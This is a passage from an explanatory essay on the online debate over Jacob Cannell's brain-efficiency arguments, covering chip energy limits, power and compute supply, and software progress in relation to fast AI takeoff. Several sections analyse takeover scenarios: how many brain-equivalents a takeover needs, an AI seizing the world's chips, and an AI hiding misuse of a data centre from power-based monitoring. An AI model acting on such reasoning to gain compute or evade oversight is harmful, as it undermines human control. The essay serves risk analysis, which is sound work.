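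The other person to withdraw was the critic who thought Cannell had confused modelling a synapse with what the synapse computes. This critic found Cannell's way of arguing tiresome and quoted phrases such as "this is just nonsense" and "completely irrelevant". Cannell replied that "nonsense" accurately described the claim that neurons are harder to rearrange than transistors. He argued that brains constantly rewire themselves, which a finished chip can't do. The critic replied once more to explain that the claim was about what an engineer can do while designing a chip.

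Byrnes, however, thanked him for "extraordinary patience", and a critic who admitted to being grouchy appreciated his polite and helpful replies. He was much rougher in his public remarks about Yudkowsky, whom he called "completely out of his depth".

### Strong claims and qualified ones

Wentworth thought the cooling argument was the clearest case of a wider problem. Cannell would make a striking claim and, when a critic attacked it, defend it with a qualification that made it true but too weak to support his conclusions about superintelligence. Several of the disputes fit this description.

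| What Cannell wrote | What he defended |
|---|---|
| The brain is near the thermodynamic limits on computing | It is near the limits for conventional, irreversible computers |
| Wires have a fundamental minimum energy per nanometre | Wires can use less energy if they are larger or slower |
| A gigahertz brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun | It would be that hot in a vacuum with no cooling |
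| A superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware | Digital minds can think much faster, but must use as few steps as a brain does |

Cannell answered that Wentworth had quoted the last of these out of context. DaemonicSigil partly sided with Cannell, telling another reader that a careful reader of the original post would find disclaimers limiting it to irreversible computers and near-term technology.

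Wentworth's complaint is fairer to some rows than to others. Besides the disclaimers that DaemonicSigil mentioned, Cannell's post made exceptions for optical and superconducting wires, but not for ordinary copper at a low voltage, the case his critics used against him. It did not qualify its claim about the gigahertz brain. When Cannell explained his position on wires under Byrnes's post, a commenter found the explanation much clearer than before, but thought he was "walking back" some of his stronger statements and was still wrong about the physics.

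### An outside estimate for chips

Erdil later studied one of the disputed quantities with two colleagues. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much more efficient silicon chips could become using CMOS, the standard way of building digital chips from transistors. They presented the work at an engineering conference and thanked Michael Frank, whom Cannell had cited, for his comments.

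They wrote the energy of one arithmetic operation as

E = QN + CLNV²,

where Q is the energy to switch a transistor, N the number of transistors that switch, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of each wire and V the voltage. They assumed one wire per switch, and gave each quantity a range:

| Quantity | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
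| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance, C (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length, L (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Voltage, V (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range from about 40 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

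Cannell had estimated that the GPUs of 2021 were about two orders of magnitude from their limits, then argued that one order of magnitude was more likely. The first estimate is well within the range that Ho and colleagues found, but the second is nearly two standard deviations below their central estimate.

The difference comes largely from wires. At the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), Q is about 1.1 electronvolts, almost exactly Cannell's energy for a reliable bit. Charging a wire nearly 50 nanometres long also takes about 1.1 electronvolts. Cannell had reduced his estimate from a hundredfold to tenfold by assuming that each transistor needs about ten tiles of wire, each using one electronvolt. With the capacitor formula, most of that reduction disappears. So his bit energy is reasonable for conventional transistors, but his wire energy is too high.

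Ho and colleagues agreed with him on other points. They thought wires probably now used more of a chip's power than transistors did, and complained that earlier estimates of the limits tended to neglect wires. They also found that the capacitance of a metre of chip wire had hardly changed since 2007. They cited an industry forecast that the spacing between transistors would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

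The paper does not estimate the brain's efficiency, but a rough comparison is possible. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per joule. If a synaptic operation is worth one 4-bit calculation, a chip at the paper's central estimate of the limit would be 47 to 470 times as efficient as the brain.

This comparison makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because they counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit to find an upper limit. By their figures, reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 4-bit weight would take about 90,000 times as much energy as the calculation. That supports Cannell's view that an efficient brain-like machine must keep its memory beside its processors. They excluded such machines from the estimate, along with analog and reversible ones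 and most of the low-voltage switches that Byrnes had described, so their limit applies only to the present kind of chip.

Estimates of the brain's efficiency differ far more. Cannell put the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size, while Levy and Calvert estimated that a neuron's computing is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the best possible. There is no agreed unit for the work of a synapse, whereas engineers agree on what counts as an arithmetic operation.

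A commenter on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* thought this was a more basic flaw than any the winners had found, and preferred the approach of Joe Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy researcher who had consulted more than 30 experts. Cannell had criticised Carlsmith's report for relying on too many poorly informed estimates and for misunderstanding the limits of analog computing. But Carlsmith did not claim to have found a minimum, and he warned that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

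## Could an AI make up for limited efficiency with more chips and power?

Cannell's limits mostly apply per watt, so even if he were right about all of them, an AI could still do more thinking by using more power. Readers raised this objection more than any other. In the top comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka wrote that by Cannell's own account, "a superintelligence will just make a brain the size of a factory" and then outcompete or destroy humanity quite easily. He added that people spend very little of the energy they produce on running brains.

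Habryka overstated how much more power an AI could use than a brain, putting it at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude. The Sun's entire output, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, is less than 26 orders of magnitude above the brain's 10 watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 16 above. But his argument requires a far smaller gap than that. An ordinary one-gigawatt (billion-watt) power station is already eight orders of magnitude above a brain.

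Vaniver's comparison of birds with jets, mentioned earlier in connection with living cells, was originally about brains. Vaniver argued that efficiency is a fraction, so it depends on what you divide by. Calories from petroleum, for example, are so much easier to get than a bird's food that a less efficient plane can be the cheaper way to travel. DirectedEvolution suggested other measures, such as the number of brain-sized intelligences produced each year. People do badly on that measure because raising a capable adult takes about twenty years, while a company can copy a trained network as fast as it can load it onto more chips.

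Cannell didn't dispute that more chips and power could make up for limited efficiency, so the remaining disagreement is about quantities. He told DirectedEvolution that energy is not an especially "taut constraint" on early AGI and becomes one only for a superintelligence.

### The electricity bill

Byrnes thought electricity was cheap enough for an AI to make up for limited efficiency by using more power. In the prize thread, he wrote that if an AI as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost much less than his local minimum wage.

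A machine that uses 1,000 times as much power as the brain's 20 watts needs 20 kilowatts. American industrial customers pay roughly 9 cents for a kilowatt-hour and households roughly 18, so the machine's electricity costs $1.80 or $3.60 an hour. Cooling and other equipment typically add about 30 percent to the power that the computers use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. That raises the cost to $2.34 or $4.68. Byrnes is right, since both figures are well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25, and many states set theirs at twice that. But a machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would cost $23 an hour even at the industrial price.

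Cannell had made a similar estimate in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. He supposed that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on a megawatt. Power and cooling would then cost about $2,000 a year per agent. Renting the hardware would bring the total to about $5,000, or $20,000 with the GPUs that large companies use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that "$2,000/yr per agent is nothing". Cannell answered that energy is always an engineering constraint and would make up a growing share of the cost as chips stopped improving and owners kept them for longer.

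Electricity is still a small share of the cost of using a GPU. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, so with cooling it uses about 8 cents of industrial electricity an hour. Cannell's estimate for renting all the world's best GPUs in 2023 works out to a little over a dollar an hour for each, so electricity was less than a tenth of the rental price.

One critic in the same thread compared energy with cheese. An AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable either, but nobody thinks that cheese efficiency matters to the future of AI. Cannell called the analogy nonsensical because computing consists of organised energy, not cheese. His better examples were machines that, unlike an AI in a data centre, have to carry their own energy supply and computers. He allowed about 200 watts for the computer in a self-driving car, and thought that robots lag behind other AI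 partly because they can't carry enough computing power.

### Where the 100 terawatts comes from

Cannell called habryka's claim about power stations "wildly ridiculous". He calculated that a gigawatt could run about a million GPUs at a kilowatt each. He estimated that a cluster this size would be 50 to 100 times as large as the one that trained GPT-4 and would cost over $100 billion to build. He did not think even 100,000 copies of the model it produced could easily disempower humanity.

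Cannell added that the same power station could eventually run 100 million human-level AIs at 10 watts each. Habryka took this as an admission that energy was no bottleneck at all. Cannell replied that those AIs would need neuromorphic hardware as efficient as a brain, which was a long way off.

His most daunting figure is the 100 terawatts he cited in his argument against nanotechnology, which is the power needed to run 10 billion brain-equivalents at 10 kilowatts each. That total depends on how much power it takes to match one brain and how many brains the AI has to match, so the table varies both.

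| Brains to match | At 10 watts each | At 1 kilowatt each | At 10 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 kilowatts | 5 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 1 megawatt | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| 10 million | 100 megawatts | 10 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |
| 10 billion | 100 gigawatts | 10 terawatts | 100 terawatts |

The brain runs on 10 watts. Cannell used 1 kilowatt for GPUs in 2022 and 10 kilowatts in 2023. Switching from GPUs to hardware as efficient as a brain changes the power needed by a factor of 1,000 at most. The numbers of brains in the first column, all given by people in the dispute, change it by a factor of two million. So the 100-terawatt figure depends mainly on assuming 10 billion brains, a number that thermodynamics does not determine.

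The power needed per brain is uncertain too. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a single gaming GPU would probably be plenty for an AI as capable and as fast as a person. It estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or about one bit for every thousand synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in a gaming GPU's memory. Cannell allows about 10,000 gigabytes.

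### How many brains would a takeover need?

One commenter didn't know anyone who would defend the figure of 10 billion, and thought it was at least five orders of magnitude too high, which would make it at most 100,000. The commenter thought simulating 10 million people would probably be enough, and that an AI could manage with far fewer because it would avoid most of the waste in how people coordinate. Another said that most people spend most of their time stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, and that no number of average people can replace one expert.

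*Brain Efficiency* estimated, by counting arithmetic operations, that Nvidia's 2021 output was equivalent to 5 million brains. Byrnes cut this to 5,000 because memory is the tighter limit. He still thought that was enough for a takeover, and compared the AI with the conquistadors, or with Hitler and Stalin, who each took over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain. The comparison shows that conquest doesn't require outthinking everyone else combined. But Hitler and Stalin had millions of people carrying out their orders, and an AI would have to recruit, deceive or replace such people. Its chances would depend on how well it did that, which a count of brains doesn't measure.

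Cannell conceded much of this. He admitted that 10 billion might be too high for killing humanity, and said he had been picturing a humanity with plenty of computers and AIs of its own. His number was closer to an estimate of the intellectual work needed to invent a new way of making computers, which he thought comparable to all the work that has gone into today's chip factories. Taking over the world, he wrote, "would probably require less". This concession matters more than the arithmetic, because the 100-terawatt requirement may well rule out a machine built on 2023 chips that exceeds humanity's combined intelligence, but it doesn't rule out one that could take control.

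Ten kilowatts per brain is about what the United States already uses per person, by one commenter's estimate of 3,300 gigawatts in total. The same commenter calculated that American brains use 6.6 gigawatts, while the country's food system uses about 500, or 1.5 kilowatts per person. That is more than Cannell's 2022 figure for an agent on GPUs.

Some readers still saw the electricity limit as good news. One had imagined that a fast takeoff would level off only far beyond humanity's collective intelligence. After reading Cannell, this reader expected the world's power supply to stop it at around a billion brain-equivalents. Another replied that humans would be past the point of no return long before AI reached that limit, and that energy is a poor measure of ability. SpaceX's staff can launch rockets and the same number of fourteen-year-olds can't, even though both groups eat about the same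 amount.

One commenter considered training habryka's factory-sized brain as a single giant mind, and assumed that a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, a network 10,000 times larger also needs 10,000 times as much data, so training it takes 100 million times as much computing, or 10³⁶ operations. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would need about a million years for that. This is a strong objection to building one giant mind, but it does little to weaken habryka's argument, because an AI that has already been trained can fill the factory with copies of itself.

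### The cost of moving data

Cannell expected scaling to be hard partly because he thought GPUs had little efficiency left to gain. He estimated that they were one or two orders of magnitude from their limits by comparing the roughly 100 watts a real chip used with the 1 watt its transistors would need at 1 electronvolt per switch.

By 2023 Cannell saw even less room for improvement. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he estimated that an existing switch used 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules and that the practical minimum for a fast one was 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so energy use could fall only 2.5-fold. Manufacturers might still fit fifty times as many transistors into each square centimetre, but running them all at once would produce twenty times as much heat from the same area. Cannell therefore expected designers to leave much of the chip switched off at any moment. Ho and colleagues were far more optimistic,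 with a central estimate that left room for a 200-fold improvement over the H100.

Arithmetic is not where most of the energy goes, however. A GPU keeps a network's weights in separate memory chips, a centimetre or more away. With Cannell's figure for wires, fetching one 8-bit weight over a centimetre takes

8 bits × 10⁷ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules ≈ 10⁻¹¹ joules.

At 10¹⁴ fetches a second, this gives the kilowatt that he quoted to Yudkowsky. If the GPUs read every weight 100 times a second, whether or not a neuron has spiked, they need much more power. *Brain Efficiency* gives 300 kilowatts for a brain-sized network of 10¹⁵ bits whose memory is 3 centimetres away. The brain moves only its neurons' signals, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than weights.

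These figures are, if anything, too low. With Ho and colleagues' figure for reading external memory, the 1 kilowatt would become 4 kilowatts and the 300 kilowatts would become 500.

Running many copies at once makes the power demand manageable, because one memory fetch can serve them all. With 1,000 copies, the 300 kilowatts comes to 300 watts each, which is how Cannell could arrive at a total of 1 kilowatt per agent. The inefficiency of GPUs would therefore be a serious handicap to an AI running as one very fast mind, but a much smaller one to an AI running as many copies working in parallel.

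### Moore's law and a bet nobody made

Cannell was confident that Moore's law was nearly over. He cited the public plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Moore's law was dead. He expected neuromorphic chips to take over eventually, but said they were much harder to develop and offered comparatively small gains.

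Habryka replied that AI developers care about how much computing they get for a dollar, not how many transistors fit on a chip, and that two analyses had found computing per dollar was still improving at about the old rate. He offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that operations per dollar would more than double every three years for the next six. To win, he would need more than a fourfold improvement by April 2029.

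Cannell said he might accept once they had agreed what counted as an operation, which chips to include and how to measure prices. They never agreed, and the bet lapsed. Later he wrote that he should probably have taken it, at least for the chips that most teams were using to train large models. The H100 had just replaced the A100, and its price had risen as much as its performance. He also clarified that he had meant transistors, and that he expected some further progress in operations per dollar even after Moore's law ended.

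A single new chip sold during a shortage is a poor test of a six-year trend. By January 2026, Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the B300 and less than 10 percent from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The B300 came out about three years after the H100 and performs somewhat more than twice as many 8-bit operations a second. To match habryka's rate, it could cost at most about a quarter more than the H100. With 4-bit operations, which the H100 has no special circuits for, the B300 is roughly seven times as fast and could cost more than three times as much. Cannell was right to want a definition first, because the choice of precision could decide who won.

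Energy efficiency has improved slowly, much as he expected. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which at 700 watts is 2.8 trillion operations per joule. The A100, released in 2020, performed about 1.6 trillion. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips have a combined capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s and use over 10 gigawatts, which works out to roughly 3 trillion operations per joule. The brain performs 10 to 100 trillion synaptic operations per joule by Cannell's count.

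### What the industry has built since 2023

Cannell's figures for chip supply held up much worse. He told habryka that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs for business customers a year, so nobody could fill a million-GPU data centre unless the company grew about tenfold. Elsewhere that week he put its output at a few hundred thousand. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, Nvidia shipped chips equal to 2.96 million H100s, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Each new chip is equivalent to two or more H100s, so Nvidia shipped something over a million chips that quarter, about fifty times the annual rate Cannell had given habryka.

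The gigawatt data centre, once a thought experiment, now exists in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computers at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, could draw 1,037 megawatts. It puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 megawatts, though another Epoch AI page lists it at 1,246 and ranks it first. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

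At 10 kilowatts per brain, New Carlisle could run about 100,000 brain-equivalents, the same number left after reducing Cannell's 10 billion by the commenter's five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equal to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. At Cannell's 10 GPUs per brain, they could match 1.6 million people. That is about 300 times as many as Byrnes thought enough for a takeover, but Cannell's 10 billion is still about 6,000 times larger. These estimates assume software that gets as much from the hardware as a brain would.

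One of Cannell's longer-term forecasts has held up better. In 2022 he expected the world's GPUs to overtake all human brains in about a decade if their total output tripled every year. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, the 16 million H100s can do as much raw arithmetic as 32 million brains. Matching all 8 billion people would take 250 times as many H100s, which the stock would reach around the end of 2030 if it kept tripling every year.

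Byrnes said the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to power them, and Cannell largely agreed. Ten gigawatts is only about 0.3 percent of the world's electricity.

### How much could an AI seize at once?

Even an industry that grows fiftyfold in under three years is far too slow for an AI that needs more compute within days or weeks. The sites that Epoch AI has tracked took, or will take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Cannell was right when he told habryka that buying GPUs could not provide even one order of magnitude more compute in the time a fast takeoff allows. An AI could only gain compute that quickly by taking over chips that already exist.

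In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell tried to put an upper limit on what an AI could do with more chips. He put the world's stock at under a million high-end GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. An AI that controlled all of them could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level of ability takes ten times as many as the last. At the upper estimate, the first level above human would take about 12 days. He thought it unlikely that an AI could obtain so many chips, partly because only about a tenth of them were available to rent. It would also have to train efficiently across machines all over the world, or its useful computing power would fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

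With the chips that existed in late 2025, the same step would take 17 hours at full speed. The AI might not need machines all over the world. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 alone would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. That one site would have more computing power than Cannell had counted for the whole world, and could finish the step in about ten days. His bound depends on how much hardware exists rather than on a law of physics, so it has weakened as new data centres have opened.

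Cannell anticipated this objection, writing that more hardware also makes a sudden takeover harder because everyone else has more computers and better AIs too. The distribution of chips supports him. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If they had equal shares, an AI that started with all of one company's chips and seized every other AI chip in the world would have about 12 times as much computing power. That is about one order of magnitude, and a fast takeoff as Cannell describes it needs many. But an AI that could take control with a few thousand or a hundred thousand brain-equivalents wouldn't have to seize any chips, because its developer would already have supplied enough.

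The reader who expected the power supply to limit a takeoff also hoped that a surge in electricity use would reveal a dangerous AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch estimates their power by finding chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial photographs. But such photographs would reveal only an AI that needed new buildings. An AI that misused a data centre its owners already kept busy would draw about as much power as they expected.

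## Does an efficient brain leave room for rapid gains from better software?

An AI that can't get more chips quickly can still try to make better use of the ones it has by improving its software, which doesn't change the chips' thermodynamics. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell agreed with habryka that, with nanotechnology ruled out, the main crux was how much room software had to improve. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* also places most of the uncertainty about a fast takeoff in software.

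Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's software would turn out to be less than 1 percent as efficient as the theoretical maximum, which leaves room for at least a hundredfold improvement. Cannell doesn't deny that software could improve that much, though he can seem to. In a footnote to his second post, he says he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM [orders of magnitude] improvement here or there". He gave no details because he thought searching for such evidence was hard to distinguish from searching for a way to design AGI. He says developers will probably need much of this improvement just to reach powerful AGI, so he expects much of it to come before AI reaches human level and can set off a takeoff.

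### Seeing in a hundred steps

Cannell's most concrete evidence for efficient brain software comes from vision. People recognise an object in at most about a hundred sequential steps, and *Brain Efficiency* infers that the brain learns circuits with close to the fewest steps possible.

The post then describes what the circuits do. The retina compares the brightness of each point with that of its surroundings, which compresses the image because neighbouring points in natural scenes usually look alike. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, picks out simple patterns such as edges at particular angles. When engineers train artificial networks on natural images, with each unit connected to only a small patch, the first layers nearly always develop similar detectors. If they don't, something has usually gone wrong. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains that these detectors are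 a good choice because they let a network describe a natural image with only a few active units.

This is good evidence about early vision, since nobody designs the edge detectors into the artificial networks. Cannell extends it to the rest of the brain by arguing that the cortex is a general-purpose learner. If an experimenter wires the visual part to the ears instead of the eyes, it learns to process sound.

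But a circuit with few steps can still be wasteful, because it may use far more neurons at each step than the task needs. And a learning method that works well for images could be mediocre at planning. Another footnote in *Brain Efficiency* excludes the methods people use to discover theories of physics or invent AI algorithms. Those are the methods an AI would most need to improve to speed up AI research.

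### Learning from less data

Cannell's argument about learning starts from the premise that no learner can test more models of the world in its lifetime than the number of operations it performs. Each bit of evidence rules out about half the models the learner holds, and it can replace them with new ones. If good models are spread evenly among the possible ones, the learner's errors should fall as a power of the computing it has used.

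Artificial networks follow power laws of this kind. Cannell concludes that brains must too, and that both belong to the best possible class of learners. Even if he is right, that doesn't rule out the gains Yudkowsky had in mind, because two learners can follow the same power law while one needs a million times as much computation as the other.

Comparisons on particular tasks are more informative. By 2021, networks could match trained people at labelling photographs after seeing about 100 labelled examples of each category. Cannell estimated that a person would need a full working week to look through the same examples once. The program EfficientZero learned to play Atari games at a human level from two hours of play, though it also simulated a huge number of game positions.

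His comparison for the board game Go contains an arithmetic mistake. He says that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, matched human champions after about 4 million positions. At 100 positions per game, that is 40,000 games, which is how many he thinks a professional plays in ten years. But he gets the 4 million by multiplying 100,000 updates by 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million. AlphaZero therefore needed 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* drops the earlier claim without comment and says that AlphaZero surpassed people by training on far more games than any expert plays.

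The largest gap is in language. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a model like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance. Warstadt and colleagues gave the same range in 2023, reporting on the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on no more words than a child hears. Developers have since closed the gap in ability mainly by adding data. Cannell puts a human lifetime at about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,500 lifetimes, and Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, trained on 36 trillion, or 3,600 lifetimes.

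Part of the difference is that people learn words after they know a good deal about the world through their senses. Cannell also points out that much internet text is repetitive and that people choose what to study. But the gap counts against his conclusion about takeoff. If the brain is an efficient learner, then a much better learning algorithm than today's exists. An AI that reached human level by reading thousands of lifetimes of text could still improve enormously by learning as well as a person does.

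### What the second post adds

Cannell's broader theory is that intelligence is simple but takes a lot of computing. A sensible network with a sound learning rule will become intelligent with enough training, and how intelligent depends on the amount of computing used. He regards the human brain as an ordinary primate brain, three times larger and trained through a childhood three times longer. On this view, an AI that edited its own source code would gain little, because most of its ability would come from what it had learned.

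*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates how much computation that learning takes. Cannell equates the brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second with up to 10¹⁶ GPU operations, because a GPU also processes inactive connections. Over a billion seconds, or 32 years, that makes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. He raises the range to 10²⁴–10²⁶ for GPUs because they are slow at fetching numbers from memory. Since a new learning algorithm has to learn everything again, every cycle of self-improvement requires a training run.

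This bound weakens as the software gets better. Suppose the first training run takes 100 days and each generation of AI finds an algorithm twice as efficient. If the AI uses the gain to finish sooner, the runs take 100, 50, then 25 days, and any number of generations fits into 200 days. If it instead uses the gain to train a more capable successor, each run still takes 100 days. Progress would be slower in both cases if each doubling were harder to find than the last. Mishka, a forum user, also expected most improvements to come from combining and fine-tuning existing models, without a full run. Cannell replied that large runs were still the only way for such models to gain lasting new knowledge.

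Cannell's post also cites the history of video games as a sign that software soon reaches the limit of its hardware. Programmers learned to use each new console fully within a few years, and nobody will ever get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600. AI software has kept improving for much longer. Neural networks were already decades old in 2012, yet *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that researchers in 2019 could match a famous 2012 image-recognition network with 44 times less computing.

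Cannell's post also responds to Yudkowsky's example of AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied that Go is a tiny world that a small, fast network can learn completely, so most of a large brain is wasted on it, while modelling the real world takes a big network and far more training. A critic objected that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game, and asked how hard a task had to be before brains could compete. Cannell suggested driving. Waymo's driverless cars now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they needed vastly more driving experience than any person gets. That fits Cannell's view that AI can be superhuman if it has enough computing and data.

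Cannell also argues that every year without a fast takeoff makes one less likely, because researchers have searched more of the possible designs and found nothing dramatically better. This argument is reasonable while people search at a fairly steady pace, but it is weaker once AIs can search much faster, which is the situation it is supposed to cover.

### How well did evolution search?

Cannell inferred in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that evolution optimised the brain's learning algorithms along with its hardware. He says evolution has been shaping neural networks for half a billion years.

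Evolution had the same amount of time for both jobs, but it couldn't use algorithms that need thousands of fast steps in a row, because neurons are too slow. In a clearer example from Cannell's own post, artificial vision networks often use one set of weights for every part of an image, so whatever they learn about an edge in one corner applies everywhere. Cannell says this is difficult or impossible for a slow brain that stores each weight in its own synapse. Engineers therefore already have at least one learning method that evolution could hardly use.

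Cannell considers it significant that AI researchers also ended up with neural networks. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* wondered whether they would have invented neural networks at all without the brain to copy. Another suggested that brains and artificial networks might both be orders of magnitude less efficient than some undiscovered method. Cannell answered that researchers had tried many other approaches. They did spend decades on systems built from hand-written rules, which neural networks outperformed, but those systems cover only a small part of the possible methods.

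A more sympathetic reader of the second post thought recent AI was decent evidence that nobody could make the brain's ways of recognising patterns much more efficient. That seemed to justify "maybe 80% confidence" that Yudkowsky was wrong about a millionfold advantage on the tasks that matter. The reader still expected fast chains of calculation to give machines some abilities that people lack.

### Einstein's brain

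Einstein's brain used about as much power as anyone else's. One commenter asked why an AI couldn't go even further if one person can do so much more science than others with the same hardware.

Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because whoever finishes first gets nearly all the credit. He also thought human intelligence levels off near the top. About 100 billion people have lived, and he saw no sign that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He attributed the unusual output of some programmers partly to an early start and years of concentrated work.

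The commenter then offered a more exact comparison, between 1,000 scientists who are better than 96 percent of their colleagues and a group of 500 such scientists plus 100 Einsteins. The commenter was 90 percent sure that the second group would achieve more in theoretical physics and 60 percent sure that it would in chemistry, and Cannell "vaguely" agreed. On that estimate, an Einstein contributes more than five very good physicists, a large gain from differences in brains and upbringing that use no extra power.

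Cannell explained the ceiling by arguing that harmful mutations hold most people back, so the smartest people show what a nearly undamaged brain can do. Another commenter recalled genetic studies finding instead that differences in intelligence, like differences in height, come mostly from many common gene variants that each add a little. If so, no living person is likely to have nearly all the helpful variants, and even the human design could produce someone smarter than von Neumann. The 100 billion people also all had brains of the same basic design, so their abilities don't show what a different design could do.

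The comparison is much better evidence for fivefold or tenfold gains than for millionfold ones. The commenter came to find Cannell's view more plausible, but still suspected that some change in software could produce exceptional ability more reliably.

### Minds that can share what they learn

Cannell thinks a takeoff already happened when our ancestors developed language. Until then, everything an animal learned died with it, but language let people build on what others knew. He believes this change can happen only once, because knowledge either passes between minds or it doesn't.

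Several readers replied that people share very little of what they know. When a great engineer dies, most of their skill is lost because they couldn't put it into words. An AI can copy its entire trained network, so copies can share anything one of them learns. Cannell agreed that this was one of the great advantages of digital minds. But he pointed out that people have already written down much of their most important knowledge, and that the most energy-efficient brain-like hardware would make copying harder, because it stores weights as imprecise physical quantities. The GPUs that run today's AI don't have this problem. Another commenter thought a few hundred engineers could solve it for brain-like hardware in a few years, for example by training a new network on the old one's outputs, and Cannell largely agreed.

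Nathan Helm-Burger suggested two other changes that no mammal can make. One is to add capacity to a mind that is nearly full. The other is to rewire a mind on a large scale, for instance by reassigning half of the visual cortex to mathematics.

The gap between apes and humans poses a further difficulty for Cannell. By his account, an ape's brain is about as efficient as ours, and people needed only about ten times as much training to develop language. So efficient brains did not prevent one species from becoming far more capable than all the others. Cannell answers that the jump came from language and won't repeat. If it could repeat in some other form, such as through direct copying of skills, a tenfold improvement in software might matter far more than one would expect from its size.

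### Does the brain learn the way AI does?

Cannell's case depends heavily on the idea that brains and artificial networks have found the same solution. Byrnes read Cannell's older posts on neuroscience and AI safety when he was first getting interested in those subjects, according to *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, and he agrees that much of the brain is a general-purpose learning system. But he said in the prize thread that he thought Cannell was wrong to say that this system does nothing fundamentally different from deep learning. He would not explain why, because he thought the details might help someone build dangerous AI, but he cited a paper arguing that similar activity in brains and artificial networks is weaker evidence than it looks.

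In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he describes brain-like AGI in general terms as a version of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In such a system, one part proposes actions, another judges how good they are, and both use a learned model of the world. A language model, by contrast, gets most of its knowledge by predicting text.

If Byrnes is right, an efficient brain makes a sudden jump more likely, because the brain would be using a powerful algorithm that AI developers haven't yet found, and whoever found it could run it on existing chips. Cannell didn't completely reject this. He replied that the basic operations of deep learning are enough to build any circuit, but that some approaches would probably beat the current kind of language model and that researchers had more to learn from the brain. Byrnes didn't share his reasons, so readers can't check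 them.

### How fast has software improved?

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and several colleagues compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

At eight months per halving, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years and a millionfold gain takes about 13 years. These are large gains for a technology that is supposed to be near its limit, and they continued throughout the period. But an AI would have to do research nearly 700 times as fast to make 13 years of progress in one week.

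| Gain in software efficiency | Time at the measured rate | Speed-up needed to do it in a year | Speed-up needed to do it in a week |
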